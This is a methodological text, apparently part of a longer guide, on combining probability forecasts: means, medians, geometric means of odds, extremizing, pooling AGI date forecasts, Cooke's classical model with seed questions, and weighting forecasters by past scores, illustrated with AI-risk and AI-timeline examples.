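| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by how many there are | 20.3% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the same number of forecasts from the top and bottom, then average the rest | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the *n*th root and convert back to a probability | 9.4% |

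The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50% have odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The product of these odds is 1/891, and its cube root, 0.104, is their geometric mean. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.104/1.104, or 9.4%. With only three forecasts, trimming one from each end leaves just the median, 10%. A funder who would act on any risk above 15% would act on the mean, 20.3%, but not on the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric mean of odds.

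The mean is the right choice when each forecast assumes a different possibility and exactly one of those possibilities is true. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the right answer is the mean, 55%. If our three forecasters hold three rival theories of AI progress, and each theory is equally likely to be correct, the right answer is 20.3%. More than four-fifths of that figure comes from the 50% forecast.

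The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when forecasters share a theory and most of their evidence, but one puts the odds three times too high and another three times too low. However, one very low forecast can dominate the result. If the lowest forecast were 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9.4% to 2.2%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A single forecast of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%, regardless of the others. This is a serious drawback for rare events, where forecasters' skill is largely untested.

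The median protects against typing errors, misread questions and people who give wild answers for effect. But it ignores how high the highest forecast is. If the forecast of 50% became 99%, the median would still be 10%. For a large panel, a trimmed mean is a reasonable compromise.

No method of combining forecasts is best for every group, because the right combined forecast depends on what each forecaster knows. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) proves this with two experts who each hold one clue. Either clue is useless alone, so both experts say 50%, but together the clues determine the answer. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't do better than 50%. In another case, one expert knows the answer and forecasts 0% or 100%, while the other knows nothing and forecasts 50%, so the mean is 25 percentage points off.

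Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasts and scored each method of combining them with a base-2 log score. Where the mean was correct, the geometric mean of odds scored only 0.002 points per question lower. Where the two forecasters had independent evidence, the correct method was to multiply their odds without taking a root. Compared with that method, the mean scored 0.089 points lower and the geometric mean of odds 0.070 points lower. Choosing between the two averages therefore mattered much less than knowing whether the evidence was independent. However, the two averages are usually close when probabilities are moderate (they give 55% and 57% for forecasts of 30% and 80%), whereas for our three forecasts one is more than double the other.

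### Measured comparisons

On real questions, simple ways of combining forecasts often do about equally well. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran their AI forecasting system ten times on each question in a ForecastBench set and pooled the answers. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. Pooling gave a modest but clear improvement, and the differences between methods were negligible. The methods might differ more with a panel of people, since ten people's forecasts are probably less alike than ten runs of one system.

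Alur and colleagues also tried to improve on the mean by having a language model read all ten forecasts and write its own. This did worse than the mean, at 0.1168, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A version that could search for facts to settle the disagreements did slightly better than the mean, at 0.1125. On another set of questions, accuracy improved sharply from one run to five and only a little more from five to fifteen, as we would expect if the runs shared many of their errors.

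With human forecasters, the choice of method has mattered more. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by over 1,300 people on geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median, and pushing the result toward 0% or 100% improved it further.

### Why averages can be too timid

Pushing a pooled forecast away from the middle is called extremizing. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

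extremized probability = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

With *a* at 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% has its odds raised from 4 to 8, which makes it 89%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain the reasoning with coins. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each forecaster gives a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they watched separate flips, the second head doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, and the pooled forecast should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so someone who sees only those forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

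The example also shows why an average of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. Suppose the forecasters always watch separate flips. When both see heads, their forecasts average 2/3, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, their forecasts average 1/3, but the coin can't be two-headed. In both cases the average is too close to 50%, the base rate before anyone saw a flip. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate.

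*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds a second reason, which applies to the mean but not the median. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecast can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%.

They tested extremizing on 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by how expert people said they were, and found the power that gave the best Brier score:

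| Pooled forecast | Best power | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, more expert | 2.43 | 21% |
| Median, more expert | 1.78 | 9% |
| Mean, less expert | 3.08 | 29% |
| Median, less expert | 2.34 | 17% |

These gains are large but would probably be smaller on new questions, because the researchers chose each power to fit the questions they were scoring. Consistent with their explanation, the median needs less extremizing than the mean, and so do the forecasts of people with more expertise, who presumably feel they are missing less information and hedge less.

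### The danger on distant AI questions

Suppose the forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50% are for an AI catastrophe by 2060. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5, a smaller power than any in the table, lowers the pooled probability from 9.4% to 3.2%. A funder who pays for safeguards against any risk above 5% would no longer pay for one, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Extremizing is justified only if the forecasters have different evidence, and people who forecast AI mostly have the same evidence. They look at the same benchmark scores and METR estimates, and the XPT's participants spent months debating each other. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar conclude that a pooled forecast needs less extremizing when forecasters collaborate or share sources, and when the problem is hard. In the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, the best power for two forecasters was 2 when their evidence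 was separate, 1.2 when each had one shared clue and one private clue, and 1 (no extremizing) when their evidence was identical.

When forecasters share information, it can be right to move the pooled forecast toward the base rate rather than away from it. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that an average gives the base rate too much weight because each forecaster starts from it, and that extremizing (moving the average away from the base rate) corrects this. If the forecasters also share most of their other evidence, the average may not give the base rate too much weight.

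The usual formula can also push in the wrong direction, because it treats 50% as the starting point. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters average 30% for tomorrow, they have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the forecast, but the usual formula would lower it. The corrected version is

extremized odds = base odds × (pooled odds / base odds)^*a*

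If the base rate for the catastrophe were 5%, extremizing with a power of 1.5 would increase the forecast from 9.4% to 12.7% instead of reducing it to 3.2%. Nobody knows the right base rate for an unprecedented event, so two analysts could reasonably extremize the same forecasts in opposite directions.

Extremizing would also have made at least one bad AI forecast worse. With a power of 1.5, the XPT superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold would have become 0.4%, and its log score would have worsened from 3.8 to 5.6. This is only one event, but it shows how an analyst who assumes that a group is too cautious can enlarge a mistake its members share.

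*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the power is also a free choice for the analyst. Resolved questions can guide that choice, but only if they resemble the new ones. When Alur and colleagues fitted a correction of this kind to their ForecastBench questions, leaving each question out of the fit when scoring it, the Brier score improved by 0.0069. A correction fitted to a different set of questions improved it by only 0.0036. Both sets were short-range questions answered by the same AI system, and they differ from each other much less than questions about this year's elections differ from questions about AI in 2060.

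For distant AI questions, it is safer not to extremize. Some panelists have private knowledge, especially those who work at AI companies, so the ideal power may be a little above 1, but we have no good way to estimate that power.

### Pooling dates

Forecasts of when something will happen raise a further choice. Suppose Petra's median date for AGI is 2028 and Quentin's is 2050, much like the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts. These are their chances that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year:

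| Year | Petra | Quentin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2031 | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| 2035 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2041 | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 2050 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 2065 | 99% | 75% | 87% |

One method is to average the probabilities for each year, as in the last column, which gives a pooled median of 2035 and a middle half from about 2028 to 2051. The other method is to average the quantiles, which gives a median of 2039 and a middle half from 2034 to 2048. The 25th percentile, for example, is 2034 because Petra's is 2027 and Quentin's is 2041.

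The medians are only four years apart, but the two methods give very different probabilities for the near future. Averaging probabilities gives a 26% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, while averaging quantiles gives only about 4%, even though one of the two forecasters thinks the chance is 50%. A funder deciding how fast to spend a budget would probably choose differently depending on which method the analyst used.

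Averaging probabilities is the better choice if Petra and Quentin have rival theories and we can't tell whose is right. For example, one might think that AI research is about to speed itself up and AGI may come very soon, while the other thinks a bottleneck may delay it for decades. Averaging their quantiles would put the most weight on the years in between, which neither considers likely.

Averaging quantiles is more reasonable when forecasters broadly agree and their medians differ by a few years because of small errors. In that case, averaging probabilities makes the pooled distribution too wide. McAndrew and colleagues note that an equally weighted average of calibrated distributions is always too wide, which is the same underconfidence that extremizing is meant to correct.

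Quantiles can also be undefined when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If Quentin gave AGI a 30% chance of never arriving, he would have no 75th percentile to average. LEAP avoids this by asking separately for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100. To pool its answers by year, an analyst should first multiply each person's date probabilities by that person's probability of AGI before 2100. Otherwise, the dates of someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive count as much as those of someone who is sure it will.

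### Two camps in one median

A pooled median can describe a view that almost nobody holds. If half of a panel resembles Petra and half resembles Quentin, the median might be 2039 even though hardly anyone on the panel expects AGI around then. A panel whose members all expect AGI around 2039 would report the same date. That agreement would give a planner good reason to prepare for the late 2030s, whereas with the split panel the planner should prepare for both an early and a late arrival.

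With two camps, the median can also depend heavily on how many people from each took part. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its domain experts gave 9%. If each of the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts had given their group's figure, the median would be 1% and the mean 4.8%. But about half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If the experts had dropped out at the superforecasters' rate, about 132 of them would have finished, and the median would have been 9% without anyone changing their opinion. Real answers vary within each group, so the actual jump would probably be smaller, but the pooled forecast would still depend partly on who finished the tournament.

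The mean would have moved less, from 4.8% to 5.8%, but it also weights each camp by its size. In the earlier example of the funder, weighting the forecasts of the AI Futures Project (50%) and LEAP (4%) equally gave 27%. Weighting the six authors and 339 experts equally gives about 5%, because LEAP then gets 98% of the total weight.

Headcount is a poor measure of how much evidence a camp has, because people in the same camp tend to make the same errors. If errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.5, the average of six people is about as accurate as 1.7 independent forecasters, and the average of 339 is about as accurate as 2.0. If the two camps are equally skilled and unbiased, with errors unrelated to each other's, the larger one should get about 54% of the weight. The correlation is only an illustration, and skill may justify quite different weights, but weighting by headcount would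 clearly give the larger camp too much.

Counting camps instead of people requires someone to decide what a camp is. If an analyst treats the AI Futures Project and another group with nearly the same views as separate camps, those views get double the weight. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major unsolved challenges in pooling. An organizer can at least publish each camp's forecast and weight next to the pooled forecast, so that readers who disagree with the weights can try their own.

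## Weighting experts by test questions with known answers

Equal weights give a badly overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had this problem, and they can't wait for an accident to find out whose estimates were best. Many risk analysts use a method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the late 1980s. The analyst tests experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be, and weights the experts by their results. Cooke called the method the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing.

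Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example of a seed question from a study of food-borne illness. Experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef from 2016 tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. Experts give three quantiles for each seed question, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and then answer the questions the analyst cares about in the same way.

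### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the shares observed over *N* seed questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The gap between the two sets is the relative information:

*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

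An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2*N* × *I* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). The calibration score is the probability that such a distribution gives a value at least as large as the expert's:

Calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *I*)

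Higher is better, and a score near zero means that a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do so badly. Here are two invented experts with ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2*N* × *I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Rosa | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Sam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7.27 | 0.06 |

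For Rosa, the calculation is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11) = 1.50. One answer fell outside her 90% interval, and four fell outside Sam's. Those three extra misses make his score less than a tenth of hers.

An average Brier score would be simpler, but Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, argues that it can favor the wrong forecaster. In one example, two forecasters each give chances of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply, while for the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168. This example is less damaging to the Brier score than Cooke suggests, because most people planning a picnic would prefer the second forecaster, whose underconfidence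 is easy to correct.

### The information score and the weight

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormously wide intervals, so the classical model also rewards narrow ones. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the steps. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four intervals cover, then

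Information score = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

averaged across questions. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 40 and 60 score 0.56, while quantiles of 30, 40 and 50 score 1.15. Halving the width of the 90% interval roughly doubles the score.

The expert's weight, before the analyst rescales all the weights to add up to 1, is

Weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

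If Rosa's intervals are always like the wider ones and Sam's like the narrower ones, their weights are 0.38 and 0.07, or 84% and 16% of the total. The analyst then tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting pool as if it were an expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. Any cut-off between Sam's and Rosa's calibration scores would exclude Sam. The final forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not of their quantiles.

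The cut-off is also meant to encourage honest reporting. In theory, it means that experts get the best expected score in the long run only by reporting quantiles they believe, but ten questions are too few to guarantee this.

Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a small factor, whereas Cooke found that the best and worst calibration scores generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Most experts score badly on calibration, with only 140 of the 530 in panels since 2006 scoring above 0.05.

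### How much one answer matters

If one of Sam's three low outcomes had landed just above his 5th percentile instead of just below it, a difference that might be a rounding error, his calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.06. His share of the weight would have risen from 16% to 49%.

Weights in real panels are similarly unstable. Cooke recalculated the weights of eight experts on how pollutants disperse in the atmosphere, removing each of the 23 seed questions in turn. One expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, and another's from zero to 59%. For a 2018 panel on ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%.

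Most panels use about ten seed questions. Cooke calculates that with that many, a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, has a 14% chance of getting a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated expert. The overconfident expert has only a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05. Cooke's rule of thumb is that 20 questions are enough to tell such an expert from a good one. Even 50 can't reliably separate perfect calibration from mild overconfidence, where 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. So seed questions, like tournament scores, are better for screening out poor forecasters than for ranking good ones, and the difference between a weight of 40% and one of 60% means very little.

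### Does it beat equal weights?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, pointed out that a pool can do well on the seed questions that set its weights and still do badly on new ones. The outcomes analysts care about are seldom known in time to test this, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and use the rest to compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one.

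Clemen held back one question at a time and found no significant advantage for the classical model. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same procedure on more panels. They found that the classical model's score dropped considerably on new questions, and doubted that writing seed questions was worthwhile. Their earlier analysis of 28 panels had favored performance weights. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions in half instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tried every possible split and based their main result on those that held back 20% of the questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to more panels.

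| Test | Seed questions held back | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | Ahead in 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke | Half | Ahead in 20 of 26 comparisons, from 13 panels |
| Lin and Cheng | One at a time | No significant difference over 40 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | Ahead in 26 of 33 panels; score 1.44 times as high |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | Ahead in 42 of 49 panels; score 1.63 times as high |

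(The score is the pool's calibration score times its information score. The 49 panels include the earlier 33.)

Cooke's main reply to the critics is that holding back one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. If a run of tosses has equally many heads and tails, weights based on how well each forecast fits the tosses are equal, and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's forecast fit the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, so the pooled chance of heads rises to 68%. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. The same thing happens with every toss, because removing a question always helps the experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones for the same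 panels.

The reply about unfairness is sound, but Colson and Cooke's own result also depends on what share of the questions they held back for testing. When they tried shares from 10% to 90%, performance weights won in 19 to 26 of the 33 panels. Nineteen wins could easily be chance, and the 20% share they chose tied for the most wins. They had good reasons for choosing it, chiefly that weights based on more questions are steadier. However, Cooke had recommended four years earlier that analysts use fewer than half of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights probably do have an advantage, since they came out ahead at every share, but its size is uncertain.

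### What the advantage consists of

The performance-weighted pools scored better overall because their intervals were narrower. On the questions held back in the 49 panels, the equally weighted pools were better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 compared with 0.43, but the performance-weighted pools more than made up for this with higher information scores. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weights doubled the information score, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

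*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that judging pools by the product of calibration and information may favor the classical model, which uses the same product to weight experts. Cooke had answered a similar objection in 2008, noting that weighting experts by a score doesn't always produce the pool that does best on it. That is true, but a test with a different measure would be more convincing.

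By one such measure, distance from the truth, the benefit appears smaller. Cooke and colleagues compared ways to get a single best estimate for each seed question. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as the median of an equally weighted pool of full distributions, and 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for full distributions and pooling them. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, on the same questions that were used to set the weights.

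Equal weights also protect well against overconfidence. About three-quarters of individual experts had calibration scores below 0.05, but among Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, only one equally weighted pool did. (Averaging quantiles was much worse, with 18 pools below 0.05.) Equal weights may be enough for planning around a wide range of AI outcomes, but someone who needs a narrower range to make a decision has more to gain from performance weights.

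### Lasting differences or shared luck

Performance weights make sense only if experts differ in skill and not just in luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real people's answers. If only luck separated the experts, we would expect a real panel's average calibration score to beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but this happened in 20.

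This is good evidence that something about each expert persists from question to question, but it may not be skill. If all the seed questions depend on the same trend, an optimist will be right on most or wrong on most, and shuffling would break up that pattern too.

The calibration score in Cooke's Classical Model assumes that seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated related questions and found that up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should. In three real panels on political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. If the correlation between every pair of outcomes, relative to what the expert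 expected, is at least 0.5, no number of seed questions is worth more than about seven independent ones.

On AI benchmarks, for example, a single strong model could push three of Rosa's ten outcomes from just below her 95th percentile to just above it. Her calibration score would then fall from 0.68 to 0.05, and she would lose almost all her weight in the combined forecast.

### Seed questions about AI

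Nobody seems to have used the classical model to forecast AI progress. Cooke's list of 49 panels since 2006 includes panels on volcanoes, airport safety and the spread of Asian carp, but none on AI. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes an application in a fairly close field, weighting cybersecurity experts by their answers to questions such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the past year.

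Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a related method with AI models as the experts. They weighted seven language models by their log scores on a fifth of the questions in each subject of an exam benchmark, then pooled their answers to the rest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the weighted pool got 87.8% right, compared with 83.8% for equal weights and 88.0% for the best single model. With only three strong models, the gain over equal weights on MMLU-Pro was about half as large. This suggests weighting helps most when a panel includes some weak members. But the seed questions came from the same exam as the questions used to test the pool, and seed questions can't be matched that closely to forecasts of AI in 2040.

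An analyst who wanted to try the classical model on AI forecasters would have plenty of material:

| Subject | Possible seed question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What will the best score on OSWorld be in three months? | Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together |
| Training compute | How much computing power did a particular model's training take? | Companies often keep this secret, so the "answer" may be an estimate |
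| Adoption | What share of firms will report using AI in the next official survey? | The answer depends on what the survey counts as use |
| Prices | What will the cheapest model above a given benchmark score cost to run? | One company's pricing decision can settle the question |

Test questions on a mix of subjects would be much better than questions on ten benchmarks. Some should cover areas where AI might fall short of expectations, because otherwise the test will mostly reward optimism while progress is fast.

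The answers to test questions also have to be precise. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that an analyst couldn't tell whether the true value was above or below an expert's 95th percentile of 20 hours. The analyst could instead ask experts to predict the figure METR will publish, but that partly tests whether they can predict METR's measurement errors.

### Knowing the present and judging the future

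Analysts often test experts with questions about the past because the answers are already known. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future changes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about events that haven't happened yet.

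Someone who reads every AI model announcement will know recent benchmark scores well and can safely give narrow intervals for them. How wide their intervals for 2040 should be depends on other things, such as whether current training methods will stop working or whether governments will restrict them. They can be well aware of the gaps in their knowledge of this year's models and still badly underestimate how much could change in 14 years. Asking about results due in three months is better, but still tests only short-range judgment.

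The validation studies test whether some seed questions predict results on others from the same set, so they provide no evidence that the weights remain useful over decades. The best available clue is still the correlation that Tetlock found between experts' short-term and long-term calibration, but it covers only a few years.

### Leaked and searchable answers

An expert who looks up the answers to the test questions can get a very large weight under the classical model, because it rewards narrow intervals. Suppose Tara joins Rosa and Sam, searches for all ten answers, and sets her 5th and 95th percentiles one point below and above each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. If she puts her median just above the truth on half the questions and just below it on the other half, her calibration score is 0.55 and her information score is about 3.2. She would get about 80% of the panel's total weight,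 even if her forecasts for 2040 were worthless.

In the Brexit study, only the analysts had the answers. This is hard to arrange for AI because many benchmark scores and prices are public, and a language model with web access can find them in seconds. Supervising the experts while they answer would help. Cooke and colleagues describe two ways to do this: one-on-one interviews, which cost more but let analysts explore each expert's reasoning, and group sessions, which are faster but engage each expert less. They advise against sending questionnaires to a large group and hoping that enough people reply. Interviewing a panel as large as LEAP's 339 experts would be expensive, so it is more practical to ask about figures that nobody has published yet.

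An employee of an AI company may know the answer to a test question from an unreleased result. That knowledge deserves some weight on questions about the next few months, but it is weak evidence of how well the employee can judge the next few decades. When the forecasters are AI systems, the answers may also be in their training data. An analyst should therefore test them only on outcomes from after their training ended, and cut off their access to any source that reports the results.

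## Weighting forecasters by past scores

Tournament forecasters don't need seed questions, because an analyst can weight them by their scores on questions that have already resolved. The crudest method keeps only the few best scorers. Other methods keep more forecasters but give more weight to those with better scores.

### Keeping only the top few

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) proposes ranking a panel by past accuracy and averaging the forecasts of the top *k* people, usually three to six. Relying on the top-ranked forecaster alone (*k* = 1) is risky. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

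Mannes and colleagues tested the method on 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments, about things like temperatures and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table gives errors as a fraction of the average panel member's error, with everyone ranked by their whole record up to that point:

| | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best member so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
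| Average of the whole panel | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Small crowds (average result for 2 to 10 people) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the best member, but they beat the whole panel by only 4% to 8%, and that lead wasn't statistically significant when averaged over all crowd sizes. Some sizes did significantly better than the whole panel, but the researchers tried nine sizes, and the best size differed between the two kinds of data.

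A few accurate forecasters can match a large panel because forecasters share many of their errors. Suppose everyone on a panel of 100 is typically off by 15 percentage points, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier for averages, the panel's mean forecast is typically off by 10.7 points. If five of them were typically off by only 12 points each, the mean of their forecasts would typically be off by 9.3. The five would match the full panel if their individual errors were typically only about 8% smaller than the others'.

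That calculation assumes that the five forecasters' errors are no more correlated than those of the rest. On AI questions, the people with the best scores so far may share a theory, for example that progress will keep speeding up. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, their mean is off by 11.0 points, and the full panel is the better choice even though the five are individually better forecasters.

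Small crowds are also less predictable. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) describes simulations of a contest with 57 participants, in which a pool of the top five had a better chance of finishing near the top than two other pools but more variable results. Soll, one of the method's inventors, recommends it mainly for panels of 30 to 100 people, according to Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*

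People who choose which forecasters to average tend to choose too few. Mannes and colleagues let 80 students choose among 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts over 24 periods, and only 16 students did better than always averaging all 11. Students who could choose any number of economists most often chose two. Always picking the top two from the previous period gave an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.46 for the top six.

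### Weights by rank

A less drastic method keeps every forecaster and weights them by rank. In its simplest form, the lowest-ranked of 200 forecasters gets a weight of 1 and the top-ranked gets 200, so the best forecaster counts about twice as much as the median one.

Himmelstein and colleagues used ranks as weights in both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They estimated skill from earlier questions and tested the pools on later ones, 64 in the first season and 98 in the second. These are the pools' Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

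| What the ranking used | Season 1 (202 volunteers) | Season 2 (391 paid workers) |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Test results and other traits | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Simple past scores | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Past scores adjusted for question and date | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Item response scores | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Item response scores and traits | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Weighting improved the score by 7% to 13% in the first season and 2% to 5% in the second. Most of the gain could be had with any sensible method of separating skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. The elaborate item response models added little in the first season and nothing in the second.

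The differences among the weighted pools are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. The first season's test used about 48,000 daily scores from only 64 questions, and a pool that is wrong about a question one day will probably still be wrong the next.

Item response scores predicted individual forecasters' later accuracy better in the second season than in the first (correlations of 0.55 and 0.41), but weighting improved the pooled forecast less. Perhaps the weaker forecasters' errors mostly canceled out in the second season's unweighted average, leaving less for weighting to correct.

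The Good Judgment Project used much steeper weights. Atanasov and colleagues report that in its fourth season the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one in the ordinary teams, and 13 times as much in the elite teams. The project's full method improved on a simple average from about 0.228 to 0.203 for the ordinary crowd and from 0.166 to 0.156 for the elite one, also on the scale from 0 to 2. But that method also favored recent forecasts and extremized the result, so the weights account for only part of the improvement. The gain was probably smaller for the elite crowd because it had fewer weak forecasters to discount.

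Evidence from COVID-19 is more mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compares equal weights with performance weights for pools of computer models, people and both. With one method of filling in missing forecasts, performance weights improved the computer models' pooled predictions of US deaths but not those of the other two pools. With another method, they improved the predictions of the pools that included people and worsened those of the computer models' pool. An analyst who tries several versions and reports only the best could easily overstate the benefit of performance weights.

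### Weights by contribution

An accurate forecaster who always agrees with the crowd adds little to it. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much worse the pool would have been without each person:

1. Average everyone's forecasts on a resolved question and score the result.
2. Remove one person, average the remaining forecasts and score that.
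3. Subtract the Brier score with the person from the score without them, then average this difference over all the questions the person answered. This is their contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive, and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens. Their average forecast is 60%, which gets a Brier score of 0.16.

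| | Forecast | Pool without this person | Brier score without this person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| Victor | 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wendy | 40% | 70% | 0.09 | −0.07 |

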